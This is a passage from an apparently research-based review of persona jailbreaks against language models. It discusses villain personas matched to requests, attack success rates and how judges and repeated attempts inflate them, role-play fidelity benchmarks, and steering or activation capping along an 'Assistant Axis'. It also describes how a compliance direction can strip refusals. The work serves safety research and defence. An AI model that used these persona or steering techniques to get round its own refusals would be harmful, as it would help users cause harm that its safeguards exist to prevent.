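*Persona Non Grata* offers indirect evidence from a persona it labels a calm manipulator. Calmness is one of the traits closest to the Assistant, and manipulation is presumably not. The calm manipulator gave harmful answers at rates of 21%, 52%, 36% and 43% in the four models, above the average for all personas in each. A persona labeled chaotic had similar rates of 18%, 53%, 35% and 40%, which suggests that a calm manner doesn't reduce harmful answers when the character has bad aims. But the paper doesn't report where either persona falls on the Assistant Axis.

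The only amoral expert whose position anyone has followed closely is the information broker that Lu and colleagues had Qwen play. The broker dealt in inside information, and its answers began far from the Assistant and later returned. A broker researches and advises, much like a consultant, yet telling the model to do this work illegally was enough to move it far along the axis. That starting position supports the suspicion that a malicious character close to the Assistant is hard to create.

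Afterwards, the projection shifted with the kind of question the user asked. When the user asked about the broker's background, Qwen had to invent a life story, and its answers moved farther from the Assistant. When the user asked how a hobby trader should do research, its answers moved closer. This matches the pattern the researchers found in ordinary conversations, where practical how-to questions keep a model near the Assistant and requests to adopt a voice draw it away.

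The axis therefore seems to reflect whether the model is explaining or performing at least as much as it reflects the character's values. That would be a serious weakness in a warning system, because an amoral expert does the most damage when it explains things clearly, which is also when it looks most like the Assistant. In half of the repeated runs, the projection was normal just before a harmful request that Qwen did not refuse.

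Lu and colleagues noticed one difference with near roles. Models told to be a lawyer, a researcher or a debugger usually go on describing themselves as an AI that can help with legal questions, research or code. The model can do these jobs as the Assistant, so it has little need to drop its refusals. The Assistant would not take the broker's job, so the model had to adopt a different persona to do it.

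The broker's return to the Assistant may be part of a more general tendency. *Persistent Personas?* found that models with assigned personas refused more unsafe requests as the conversation went on, moving towards their refusal rate without a persona. Lu and colleagues describe the broker's case as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", a state that the model falls back into when users ask familiar kinds of question. Another possible explanation is that an instruction has less influence on a model the further back it lies. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could run a conversation of the same length in which the user asks the broker only about its life story. The instruction would be just as old, but the questions would not call for the Assistant.

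## Which characters succeed in studies of persona-based jailbreaks?

The most successful characters in these studies are mostly villains who suit the request, such as a propagandist for a question about disinformation. That makes the studies a poor test of whether distance from the Assistant persona matters. Researchers who study attacks look for characters that work, and they have little reason to vary distance while holding everything else constant.

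### A villain for every request

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used one question for each of 43 kinds of harm that AI companies prohibited. GPT-4 answered each question 45 times while playing five characters likely to comply. The share of its answers that were harmful rose from 0.23% without a persona to 42.48% with one. The same characters raised the rate from 1.40% to 61.03% in Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% in Vicuna-33B, an open model.

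The paper describes GPT-4's increase as 185-fold, but that ratio depends on just two harmful answers among the 860 collected without a persona (0.23%). If there had been only one, the ratio would have doubled. The rise of 42 percentage points is a more stable measure.

The true rate was probably higher. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and Shah and colleagues checked its judgments against 300 answers they had labeled themselves. About 91% of the answers it flagged were harmful, but it missed roughly a third of the harmful ones. If it made errors at the same rates on GPT-4's in-character answers, nearly 60% of those answers were harmful.

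However, the standard for "harmful" was low. The judge looked for any harmful content related to the category, including offensive opinions. Averaged over the three models, the rates were 96.30% for promoting xenophobia, 82.96% for disinformation campaigns and 80.74% for promoting sexism. A character can produce much of this material just by stating its views.

Lu and colleagues reused these villains in 2026, including an embittered tutor for academic cheating and a conspiracy theorist for disinformation. In a sample of 1,100 character-question pairs, the characters raised the rate of harmful answers from at most 4.5% to at least 65.3% in each of the three open models.

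All three models had higher rates than any of the 2023 models. Villain characters from 2023 could still get harmful answers from open models released one or two years later. The higher rates don't show that newer models are easier to jailbreak, though, because the two studies used different judges and question sets.

### Why these villains can't test distance

A villain matched to the request differs from the plain assistant in several ways at once. It is probably farther from the Assistant persona, but it is also more malicious and has a reason to discuss the topic, and the role instruction may explicitly encourage bad behavior. Shah and colleagues note that models usually declined to take on such characters, so the wording also had to overcome those refusals.

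An invented example shows how this can distort the apparent effect of distance. Four characters receive the same request for help with smuggling. The rate of harmful answers starts at 2%, and each "yes" in the table adds 20 percentage points.

| Invented persona | Far from the Assistant | Malicious | Suits the topic | Told to ignore rules | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | No | No | No | No | 2% |
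| Hermit | Yes | No | No | No | 22% |
| Corrupt customs consultant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 62% |
| Pirate captain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 82% |

Someone who compared only the proofreader with the pirate might attribute the whole 80-point gap to distance, which accounts for only 20 points of it. Even if distance had no effect, the pirate would still reach 62%, so this comparison can suggest a distance effect where none exists. Comparing the hermit with the consultant hides the effect, because the nearer character gives harmful answers 40 points more often even though distance increases harm in this example.

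Most attack studies, like the comparison between the proofreader and the pirate, compare a plain assistant with a character that has every advantage, including a good fit with the request. Comparing the proofreader with the hermit would isolate the effect of distance, but a researcher looking for successful attacks would discard both because neither suits the request.

The same problem affects the results for each kind of harm. The 96.30% for xenophobia may mean that bigots are especially effective characters, or that models readily produce xenophobic opinions in any hostile voice. Testing this would require giving the bigots' questions to the other villains as well. The 275-role experiment similarly gave every role the same 440 questions, so its moderate correlation is better evidence about distance than the much larger increases in attack studies.

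### Almost no refusals, but few harmful answers

Which characters count as successful also depends on what researchers measure. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) derived personas from 35 characters in novels and films. This is a different team from the one that studied Myers-Briggs types. They selected for low refusal rates, then measured both refusals and harmful answers on two standard sets of requests.

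| Model and test set | Refused, no persona | Refused, with persona | Harmful, no persona | Harmful, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |

GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 5.0% of AdvBench's 520 requests, up from 4.8%, a difference of one answer. At least 93.7% of its answers with the persona were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model stopped refusing outright but still avoided giving harmful content.

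Counting every answer without a refusal as a successful jailbreak would give this persona a success rate of 98.7%, nearly 20 times the share of answers that the judge rated harmful.

The two measures also overlap. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini's refusal and harmful-answer rates add up to 103.5%, so at least 3.5% of its answers counted as both. Some of these may be mistakes by the judges, but the researchers did find answers that began with a refusal and then helped.

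Selecting personas by how often they drew harmful answers, rather than by how rarely the model refused, gave a different best-scoring persona. With that persona, GPT-4o-mini refused 23.7% of the TrustLLM requests, far more than with the low-refusal persona, but 45.1% of its answers were harmful, compared with 28.8% for the low-refusal persona. Ranking characters by refusals can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by harm.

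A persona that does little harm by itself may still make a model more vulnerable to other attacks, as Park and colleagues found with some everyday roles. When Zhang and colleagues combined the low-refusal persona with a published persuasion attack, harmful answers to the AdvBench requests rose to 68.1%, from 48.1% with the persuasion attack alone.

The original fictional characters were much less effective than the selected personas. With the most effective of the 35 characters, GPT-4o-mini refused 47.5% of AdvBench requests, and GPT-4o refused at least 93.7% with all of them. Characters from novels and films presumably vary widely in their distance from a chatbot, although nobody measured it. If distance alone were enough to remove refusals, at least one character should have reduced GPT-4o's refusals more.

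The persona selected on GPT-4o-mini also had very different effects on other models. On AdvBench, it lowered the refusal rate by 98 percentage points in GPT-4o, 75 in Qwen2.5 14B and 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues found that characters rank similarly by likeness to the Assistant in models from different companies, so distance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Llama may have taken on the role less fully, or its refusals may depend less on which character it plays.

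### How judges and repeated attempts change the ranking

Counting refusals can also exaggerate the success of attacks that involve no character. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Most of the answers they reviewed from one of the models only translated the request back into English.

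The gap was smaller for an attack built around a fictional scenario. Its success rate was 66% when scored by refusal phrases and 37% when scored by the model. A third judge, trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, counted no successes. The researchers don't know which judge was right because they had no independent labels for the individual answers. Stories may be especially hard to score because a judge has to decide whether a harmful passage would be useful outside the story.

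The number of attempts matters as well. Shah and colleagues reported the share of all answers that were harmful, while many other studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A character that gives harmful answers only 5% of the time would succeed at least once in 45 attempts about 90% of the time. A weak character with many attempts can therefore look more dangerous than a strong one with a single attempt. Repeated attempts can succeed even without a character. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, the model-based judge counted half of the requests as successes.

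### Do any studies compare types of character?

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare comparison of character types, though it tests a character's values, not its willingness to help with a crime. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model played 44 famous figures and answered two questions about power, with no instruction to behave badly. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers.

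The individual scores average about 5 for ten fictional villains (such as Voldemort and Sauron), 17 for 14 harmful historical figures (such as Nero and Stalin), and just over 90 for 20 benign figures (such as Shakespeare and Socrates). The model identified itself as the character about equally often for harmful figures (93%) and benign ones (97%), so how readily it took on the role doesn't explain the difference.

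This fits the values version of the prediction, since Socrates seems at least as unlike a chatbot as Stalin is. But each figure's score comes from only six answers, and nobody measured the figures' distances from the Assistant. A model playing Sauron can also say it wants to rule the world without giving the user dangerous information.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), published by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the best source of evidence on more recent models. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first asked plainly and then through a range of known attacks. Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the attacks.

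Role-play and template attacks were the most effective category, with 35.7% unsafe answers. Attacks that put the request inside a structured format reached 32.8%, while four other categories ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. A structured format doesn't need a character, so competing objectives explain its success more easily than the character-bound safety account does.

The benchmark doesn't break these results down by type of persona. It puts role play and templates in one category and doesn't disclose which attacks it used, partly to stop developers from training their models against them. The 35.7% could come from villains, professionals or some other kind of role.

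The figure can also include answers that give no practical help, because under the benchmark's rules for most kinds of harm, an answer is unsafe if it endorses harmful behavior. Villains readily endorse such behavior, so this rule may raise the figure for role play more than for other attacks.

The judge's accuracy is another problem. In a check against human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Its error rate must have been lower on the benchmark, because a judge with that many false alarms would have rated at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe, and it rated fewer. But there is no separate error rate for role play.

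Newer and larger models may resist these attacks better. Three of the five large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. In the three smaller models, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on average. Maple and colleagues caution that the large models may have misunderstood some of the altered requests. They don't publish role-play results for individual models, so it is unclear whether role play still works on the large ones.

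Other studies, such as *Persona Non Grata*, give success rates for individual characters, but a ranking from one attack may not apply to another. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, the conscientious persona that made LAA much more successful against Llama 2 7B raised PAIR's success rate by only 4 percentage points and had no effect on AutoDAN's.

Researchers could use existing categories for a fuller breakdown. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreak techniques, gives a malicious expert, a criminal and an unfiltered AI as examples of role play. The unfiltered AI would be particularly useful to study because it is still an AI that answers questions, so it may be close to the Assistant in everything except its willingness to refuse.

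MLCommons keeps its full records for authorized auditors and researchers, who could calculate rates for such types without releasing any prompts. They could also measure how far each role moved a model from the Assistant, because all eight models have open weights.

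## How well do models play characters far from the assistant?

Models play villains less convincingly than heroes, and some models drop the role. A character far from the Assistant persona can weaken refusals only if the model takes it on, so a model that is told to be a warlord but answers as the Assistant should refuse as often as usual.

The prediction therefore needs a term for role adoption:

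P(harm) = P(adopted) × P(harm | adopted) + P(not adopted) × P(harm | Assistant)

A character can look safe because it would refuse harmful requests, or because the model never really adopted the character. Most jailbreak studies so far measured only the overall jailbreak success rate, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

Yi, Jiang and colleagues built the Moral RolePlay benchmark (*Too Good to be Bad*, November 2025) to test how well models play characters with different morals. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort 54,591 character portrayals in literary scenes into four moral levels. Only 2.6% were villains, so they drew a balanced test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level.

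Each model received a character profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform the part as an expert actor. A judge model then listed the ways in which the performance contradicted the profile and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is:

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

*D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *D*ₘ is the highest single rating, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. For example, a character who speaks six times and has two inconsistencies, rated 3 and 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

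| Moral level | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Virtuous and altruistic | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains | Actively seek to harm others | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43 points, is between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Scores drop only another 0.09 from egoists to villains, so models seem to have trouble portraying selfishness even without malice.

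The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59 points, or roughly one extra severity point per character, since each severity point lowers the score by at least 0.5. On average, models play villains somewhat worse rather than refusing to play them.

### Results by model and trait

Of the 18 model versions tested, GLM-4.6 had the highest villain score (2.96) and Qwen3-Max the lowest (2.33). Skill at ordinary conversation was a poor predictor of villain score. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on a general chatbot leaderboard but ranked 14th at playing villains.

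Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the drop in scores from paragons to villains, and argue that it affects the Claude models disproportionately. The scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.64 to 0.81 points, more than the average of 0.59. But the scores of Grok 4 Fast, which the paper doesn't single out for strong safety training, fell by 0.72 to 0.75.

Among villains, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest penalties. The paper also reports that models often replace manipulation with open aggression. For a scene in which two scheming rulers try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, and the judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, and the judge deducted 8.

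This fits the idea that training for honesty makes deceit hard to portray, but the trait scores fit it less well. Manipulative villains had an average penalty of 3.39, slightly lower than the 3.43 for loyal paragons. Every character has several traits, so a trait's penalty also depends on which other traits tend to appear with it.

Reasoning before answering made little difference. Across seven models that could answer with or without it, reasoning changed the average villain score from 2.59 to 2.57 and the egoist score from 2.74 to 2.69, and left the paragon score at 3.23. DeepSeek V3.1 played villains better with reasoning (2.82, up from 2.71), while GLM-4.5 played them worse (2.55, down from 2.69).

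### Are distant characters hard to play, or just immoral ones?

Moral RolePlay ranks characters by morality, and their distance from the Assistant hasn't been measured, so the benchmark doesn't show that distance itself makes a character hard to play. Jean Valjean, the ex-convict in *Les Misérables*, is one of its paragons but may be about as unlike a chatbot as many of the villains. The published version of *Too Good to be Bad* also cautions that its findings may not apply to historical figures, mythological characters or games.

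*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a character's morality affects how well models play it. The paper tested five open models on 211 character profiles. All five scored lower when playing immoral characters, both in interviews and in scenes with several characters. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference.

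The researchers then rewrote profiles to reverse the characters' morals. In scenes played by Qwen3 235B, making good characters bad lowered the score by 22.2 points, but making bad characters good raised it by only 3.5. Rewriting may itself make a profile harder to play. If immorality costs *m* points, rewriting costs *c*, and the two simply add up, then:

*m* + *c* = 22.2 and *m* − *c* = 3.5

By this estimate, immorality accounts for about 13 points of the 22-point drop and rewriting for about 9. Immorality still seems to matter, but the full drop probably overstates its effect.

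Jun and colleagues also compared OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give the kinds of answer people prefer. Fidelity to immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7. This suggests that some of the training that shapes the Assistant also makes immoral characters harder to play. Preference training can't be the only cause, because immoral characters already had lower overall scores before it.

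### Could the danger peak at a middling distance?

If models are less likely to adopt more distant characters, but those characters are more dangerous once adopted, the overall risk could be highest for characters at a moderate distance. This is a hypothesis, and the numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the model always refuses when it stays the Assistant.

| Invented character | Distance | Role adopted | Harmful if adopted | Harmful overall |
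|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Near | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Cynical detective | Fairly near | 90% | 10% | 9.0% |
| Smuggler | Middling | 75% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Warlord | Far | 40% | 45% | 18.0% |
| Malevolent swarm | Very far | 20% | 55% | 11.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. From the smuggler to the warlord, the risk after adoption rises by half, but the chance of adoption falls by nearly half, so the overall rate goes down.

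The fidelity scores in Moral RolePlay fall too little to produce such a peak. Villains score 18% lower than paragons. If models also adopted villains 18% less often, a rise of more than about 23% in the risk of a harmful answer after adoption would outweigh that drop. Shah and colleagues' villains raised the rate of harmful answers by far more than that. This comparison is rough because a fidelity score isn't a probability of adoption.

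The hypothesis is more plausible for models that abandon a role completely. In *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), three models each played a game villain in 240 simulated conversations. Their instructions were to stay in character but also to respect signals that the player felt unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B tended to make the opposite error, continuing past the player's safety signals in 58% and 62%. The simulated players were designed to make these instructions hard to follow, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary games. Still, a peak seems more likely in a model like Haiku than in the other two.

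Lu and colleagues' 275-role experiment could provide a test without any new conversations. Their judge already recorded how fully each model took on each role when answering everyday questions. Researchers could check whether the roles that models adopted least often were also the most distant from the assistant, and whether those roles gave fewer harmful answers than moderately distant ones.

Whether a model has adopted a character can also be measured inside the model. For example, a low reading on the evil direction that Su and colleagues used could help identify cases where the model was asked to play a villain but never took on the role.

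### A poor villain can still be dangerous

Playing a character faithfully is different from complying with a harmful request. A model that plays a subtle schemer as a shouting bully gets a low fidelity score, but it may still give the user working instructions for a crime. A model that plays a villain convincingly might refuse, in character, out of contempt for the user.

Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* that a model can play a character more faithfully and also refuse more often. In their example, an ordinary model playing Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, or the musketeer D'Artagnan refuses a harmful request in the Assistant's usual manner. The researchers supplied safety rules and sample replies suited to each character, so that Krueger refused with mockery and D'Artagnan by appealing to honor. The table shows averages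 before and after this change on tests that included ten roles.

| Model | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 → 35.6 | 97.2% → 97.8% | 79.6% → 84.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 24.6 → 35.4 | 96.1% → 97.4% | 62.5% → 78.3% |

The role-play score compares a model's wording with reference replies, so it reflects a character's style and knowledge more than its values. The models also had explicit instructions to be safe. The results show that a model can refuse in a villain's voice, but not whether it would still refuse if it fully adopted the villain's aims.

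Jun and colleagues raised fidelity in the opposite way, by strengthening the influence of the immoral parts of a profile as the model wrote. In Qwen3 8B, fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4. The share of their lines that a safety model flagged as unsafe more than doubled but stayed low, rising from 0.30% to 0.69%. However, these characters were talking to one another in stories, and no user was asking for harmful help. The researchers acknowledge that someone steering such a character directly could exploit it.

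Training might make a model more harmful and also worse at playing any particular villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data, such as insecure code, damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

### What role-play training costs, character by character

Training a model on a character's dialogue should make it adopt the role more fully than a prompt does. In the 95 models that Zhao and colleagues trained in this way, the average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3 as refusals fell. The safety cost differed greatly between characters:

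| Character | Harmful requests refused after training |
|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger | 23.5% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |

The original model refused 91% to 98% of harmful requests, depending on the test set, so playing the queen may have reduced refusals only slightly or not at all. She and Hawking are both very different from a chatbot, at least in biography. Their results fit the values version of the prediction better than the distance-only version, although nobody measured how far these characters were from the Assistant.

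In a comparison of three models trained on the same ten characters, the more a model improved at role play, the less its refusal rate fell. Gemma 2 9B gained 8.7 points in role play, and its refusal rate, averaged over three test sets, fell by 7 percentage points. Llama gained 5.1 points, and its refusal rate fell by 22 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B was in between on both measures. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but these results don't support a simple trade-off in which better role play always means weaker refusals.

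A change in the training method also increased refusals without lowering the role-play score. Zhao and colleagues identified the examples that seemed riskiest for each character and kept the model's answers to those close to its original answers. Llama trained this way had almost the same role-play score as with ordinary training (26.9 compared with 26.6), but it refused 92.5% of requests on one standard test instead of 76.4%.

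The researchers inspected the examples this method flagged and found opposite patterns for good and bad characters. Gaston's flagged lines were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest of his dialogue. Hawking's showed fewer signs of his character, and the lines that sounded most like him tended to be harmless. A more faithful portrayal may therefore help preserve refusals when the model plays Hawking but weaken them when it plays Gaston.

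*The Rise of Darkness* found that safety scores fell as villain dialogue increased, but it measured safety with a multiple-choice test. A model can choose a more offensive or biased answer on such a test without being more willing to help with a crime. The paper also argues that villains become dangerous mainly when a request closely fits their background. A model trained to play a villain might therefore answer one kind of harmful request and still refuse others, and an average refusal rate would hide that difference.

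## Does moving a model towards the assistant restore its refusals?

Moving a model towards the assistant roughly halves the harmful answers it gives to villain prompts, but mostly doesn't restore its refusals. Instead of refusing, the model usually gives a harmless answer on the same topic.

The correlation between distance from the assistant persona and harm could come from a third factor, such as the malicious aims that come with a role like the demon. Steering experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers add a direction to the model's activations while it writes, which changes the model's position without changing the prompt.

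Steering still changes more than a model's distance from the assistant persona. The Assistant Axis includes everything that tends to separate the default assistant from the characters the model plays, from tone to values, and steering along it changes all of that at once.

### Pushing a model along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues first checked that steering changes which character a model plays. They assigned the models 50 roles near the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked them about themselves. Models steered away from the assistant took on these roles more fully. Qwen, told to be a debugger, gave itself a human name and more than a decade of experience, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. Strong steering tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, which fits the earlier finding that the far end of the axis is strange rather than evil.

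In the main test, the 1,100 pairs of villain and question described earlier drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without steering, depending on the model. Steering the models towards the assistant cut these rates substantially, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. For example, steering led Llama, playing an eco-extremist, to suggest disrupting a business with boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism and cyberattacks.

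Earlier studies found personas that nearly eliminated refusals while adding few harmful answers. Here harmful answers fell while refusals hardly changed, so a researcher counting only refusals would have missed most of the benefit.

The harmless answers suggest that steering changes how the model interprets the question. When Qwen played the tax evader, it answered a question about overhead costs by advising on shell companies. With steering, it recommended better supplier contracts instead. But in some steered answers, Qwen seems to miss the danger altogether. It treated a trafficker's question about finding victims partly as one about recruiting staff. That answer is less harmful than the original, but it doesn't show that the model recognized the request and chose not to help.

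Pushing the models away from the assistant raised the harmful rate only slightly. One reason could be that the rate was already high. If a model gives harmful answers 88.5% of the time, its rate can rise by at most 11.5 percentage points.

Yoo and colleagues ran a test in which the rate of harmful answers had more room to change. They translated a well-known jailbreak, which casts the model as an amoral chatbot, into nine languages and combined it with 315 harmful requests in each. Without steering, Qwen 3 32B gave clear and useful harmful help 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, a relative drop of 55%. Steering away from the assistant raised it to 57.7%, an increase of 6.6 points out of a possible 48.9.

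The push away from the assistant was weaker than the push towards it, so the two changes aren't directly comparable. Still, we would expect a small rise if distance permits harm rather than causing it, because moving a model farther would add little once it is far enough from the assistant to play the villain.

The language used to build the axis made a small difference. Pushing the model away from the assistant along an axis built in the conversation's language produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than pushing it along the English axis. A strong push towards the assistant worked about equally well with either axis.

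### Activation capping

Constant steering alters every reply, including those that need no correction, and Anthropic notes that this risks making the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model's projection onto the axis falls below a set minimum. (The name is slightly confusing, since on this axis the "cap" is a floor.) At each token, it changes the activations *h* as follows:

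*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum projection. If the projection is at least τ, the last term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of *v* to bring the projection up to τ.

On the invented map from earlier, the assistant is at (4, 0) and the murderous warlord is at (−2, −3). With τ = 4, the warlord's first coordinate is 6 below τ (−2 − 4 = −6), so capping adds 6 and moves the warlord to (4, −3).

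*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) explains that smaller changes are preferable because large ones can move activations outside the range the model normally produces, where its text may become incoherent or its abilities may suffer. Capping adds only what is missing, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount every time.

Lu and colleagues tried capping with several minimums and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best settings cut harmful answers to the villain prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic reports a cut of roughly 50% in its summary for general readers.

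The best minimum was close to the assistant's own average projection. Many ordinary replies probably fall below that average, so the minimum would slightly raise their projections too. The test scores suggest that these small changes do no serious damage, at least in English.

The same minimum would interfere much more in other languages. Lu and colleagues had set it using English answers. Yoo and colleagues compared it with the plain assistant's average position in 31 languages, and only the English average was above it. In the other 30, capping would push the model even when nobody had asked it to play a character.

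The four tests also don't measure how well a capped model can write villains for a novelist. A related experiment suggests that capping could weaken this ability. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) constrained a group of persona directions during fine-tuning, the further training that can make a model broadly malicious. The constraint reduced the malice, but a score for the model's ability to portray a capable bad author on demand fell from 9.31 to 3.50. A random constraint of the same size left the score at 9.56. Capping acts while the model writes, not during training, so it could do less damage to this ability.

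### Why some harmful answers survive

A 60% cut to the original rates leaves harmful answers about 26% to 35% of the time, and a 50% cut would leave them 33% to 44% of the time. Without any role, the same models gave harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. If position on the axis fully explained the harmful answers, capping should have brought the rate down to about that level.

The invented map suggests one reason why moving the model towards the assistant didn't restore its refusals. Capping moves the warlord along the axis but leaves the second coordinate, which stands for malice, at −3. The capped warlord ends up near the ruthless consultant at (4, −5), who is close to the assistant on the axis but still wants to do harm. This kind of character looked hard to create with a prompt earlier, but capping comes closer to creating one, and the result is often dangerous. This is some evidence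 that a character with bad aims can give harmful answers even when it is fairly close to the assistant.

The evidence from capping isn't conclusive, because capping may not move the model all the way to the assistant's position. Lu and colleagues capped an eighth of Qwen's layers and a fifth of Llama's. The other layers still process the villain's instructions, and information about the character can pass through the capped layers along directions that aren't capped. The researchers also acknowledge that the axis may miss parts of the Assistant persona.

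Capping can leave a role in place. In their conversation with the corrupt information broker, the capped Qwen kept the character's name and job, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused outright instead of helping with crimes.

Danilov and colleagues found a similar distinction in Gemma 3 4B, where different internal features restore different parts of the Assistant. Strengthening one type makes a character adopt Assistant habits, such as offering help, while keeping its own identity. Strengthening another makes the Assistant itself reappear and comment on how it would play the part, usually even after the character has begun speaking. The second type appeared only in the early layer they studied. A single push along the Assistant Axis may therefore combine changes that researchers could make separately. The characters in this study were harmless, so nobody has tested which of these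 changes would restore refusals.

### A compliant model that stays near the assistant

Zhong and Li found a way to remove most refusals that barely involves the axis, so distance from the assistant is probably not the only thing that weakens them.

They calculated a compliance direction and a refusal direction for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The compliance direction is the model's average activations under instructions to be compliant minus its average activations under instructions to be uncompliant. The refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this kind of refusal direction can stop a model from refusing.

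The table gives the cosine similarities of these directions with one another and with the Assistant Axis. A negative value means two directions partly oppose each other.

| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and the Assistant Axis | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Refusal and the Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Compliance and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |

The compliance direction is nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis. Pushing Llama 10 units towards compliance would unexpectedly move it about 1 unit *towards* the assistant. Capping would therefore not stop this push, because it acts only on movement away from the assistant.

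In the second row, the refusal direction is also nearly at right angles to the axis, so pushing a model towards the assistant adds almost no refusal signal directly. This may help explain why steered models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing, although Lu and colleagues studied larger models.

Pushing Llama towards compliance lowered its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. When Zhong and Li also removed the activations' component along the compliance direction, the refusal rate rose back to 96.8%.

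That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because they removed the component at the same point in the network where they had added it, which largely undoes the intervention. Removing it slightly later is a better test, because by then the added component has affected some of the model's processing. Refusals then returned to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that later point left them at 1.6%, so the effect seems to depend on this particular direction.

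More than half of Llama's replies were degenerate text, so some refusals may have disappeared because the intervention damaged the model's ability to write. The effect was smaller in Qwen, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9% and removing the compliance component restored them to 67.1%. Real compliance rose from 5.1% to 30.0%, so the intervention did more than produce degenerate text.

It is also debatable whether this direction represents a persona. Zhong and Li showed that directions for eight traits, such as hostility and patience, change a model's manner in the expected ways, but compliance was not among the eight. The direction might represent a character who never objects, or just a tendency to follow instructions. If it is only a tendency, these results support the theory of competing objectives at least as well as the character-bound safety account.

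Zhong and Li created this state by editing activations, and a user typing a villain prompt might never produce it. They did not check whether ordinary persona jailbreaks move models in the same direction. The experiment shows that models can lose refusals without moving away from the assistant, but not that jailbreaks usually work this way.

### Where the refusal gets lost

Role play can also stop a model from refusing while the model still detects that the request is harmful. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* measured this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. The difference between the model's average activations on the two sets serves as a harm signal. If *r* is the signal for plain requests and δ is the signal with the role-play framing, the score is:

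score = (δ · *r*) / ‖*r*‖²

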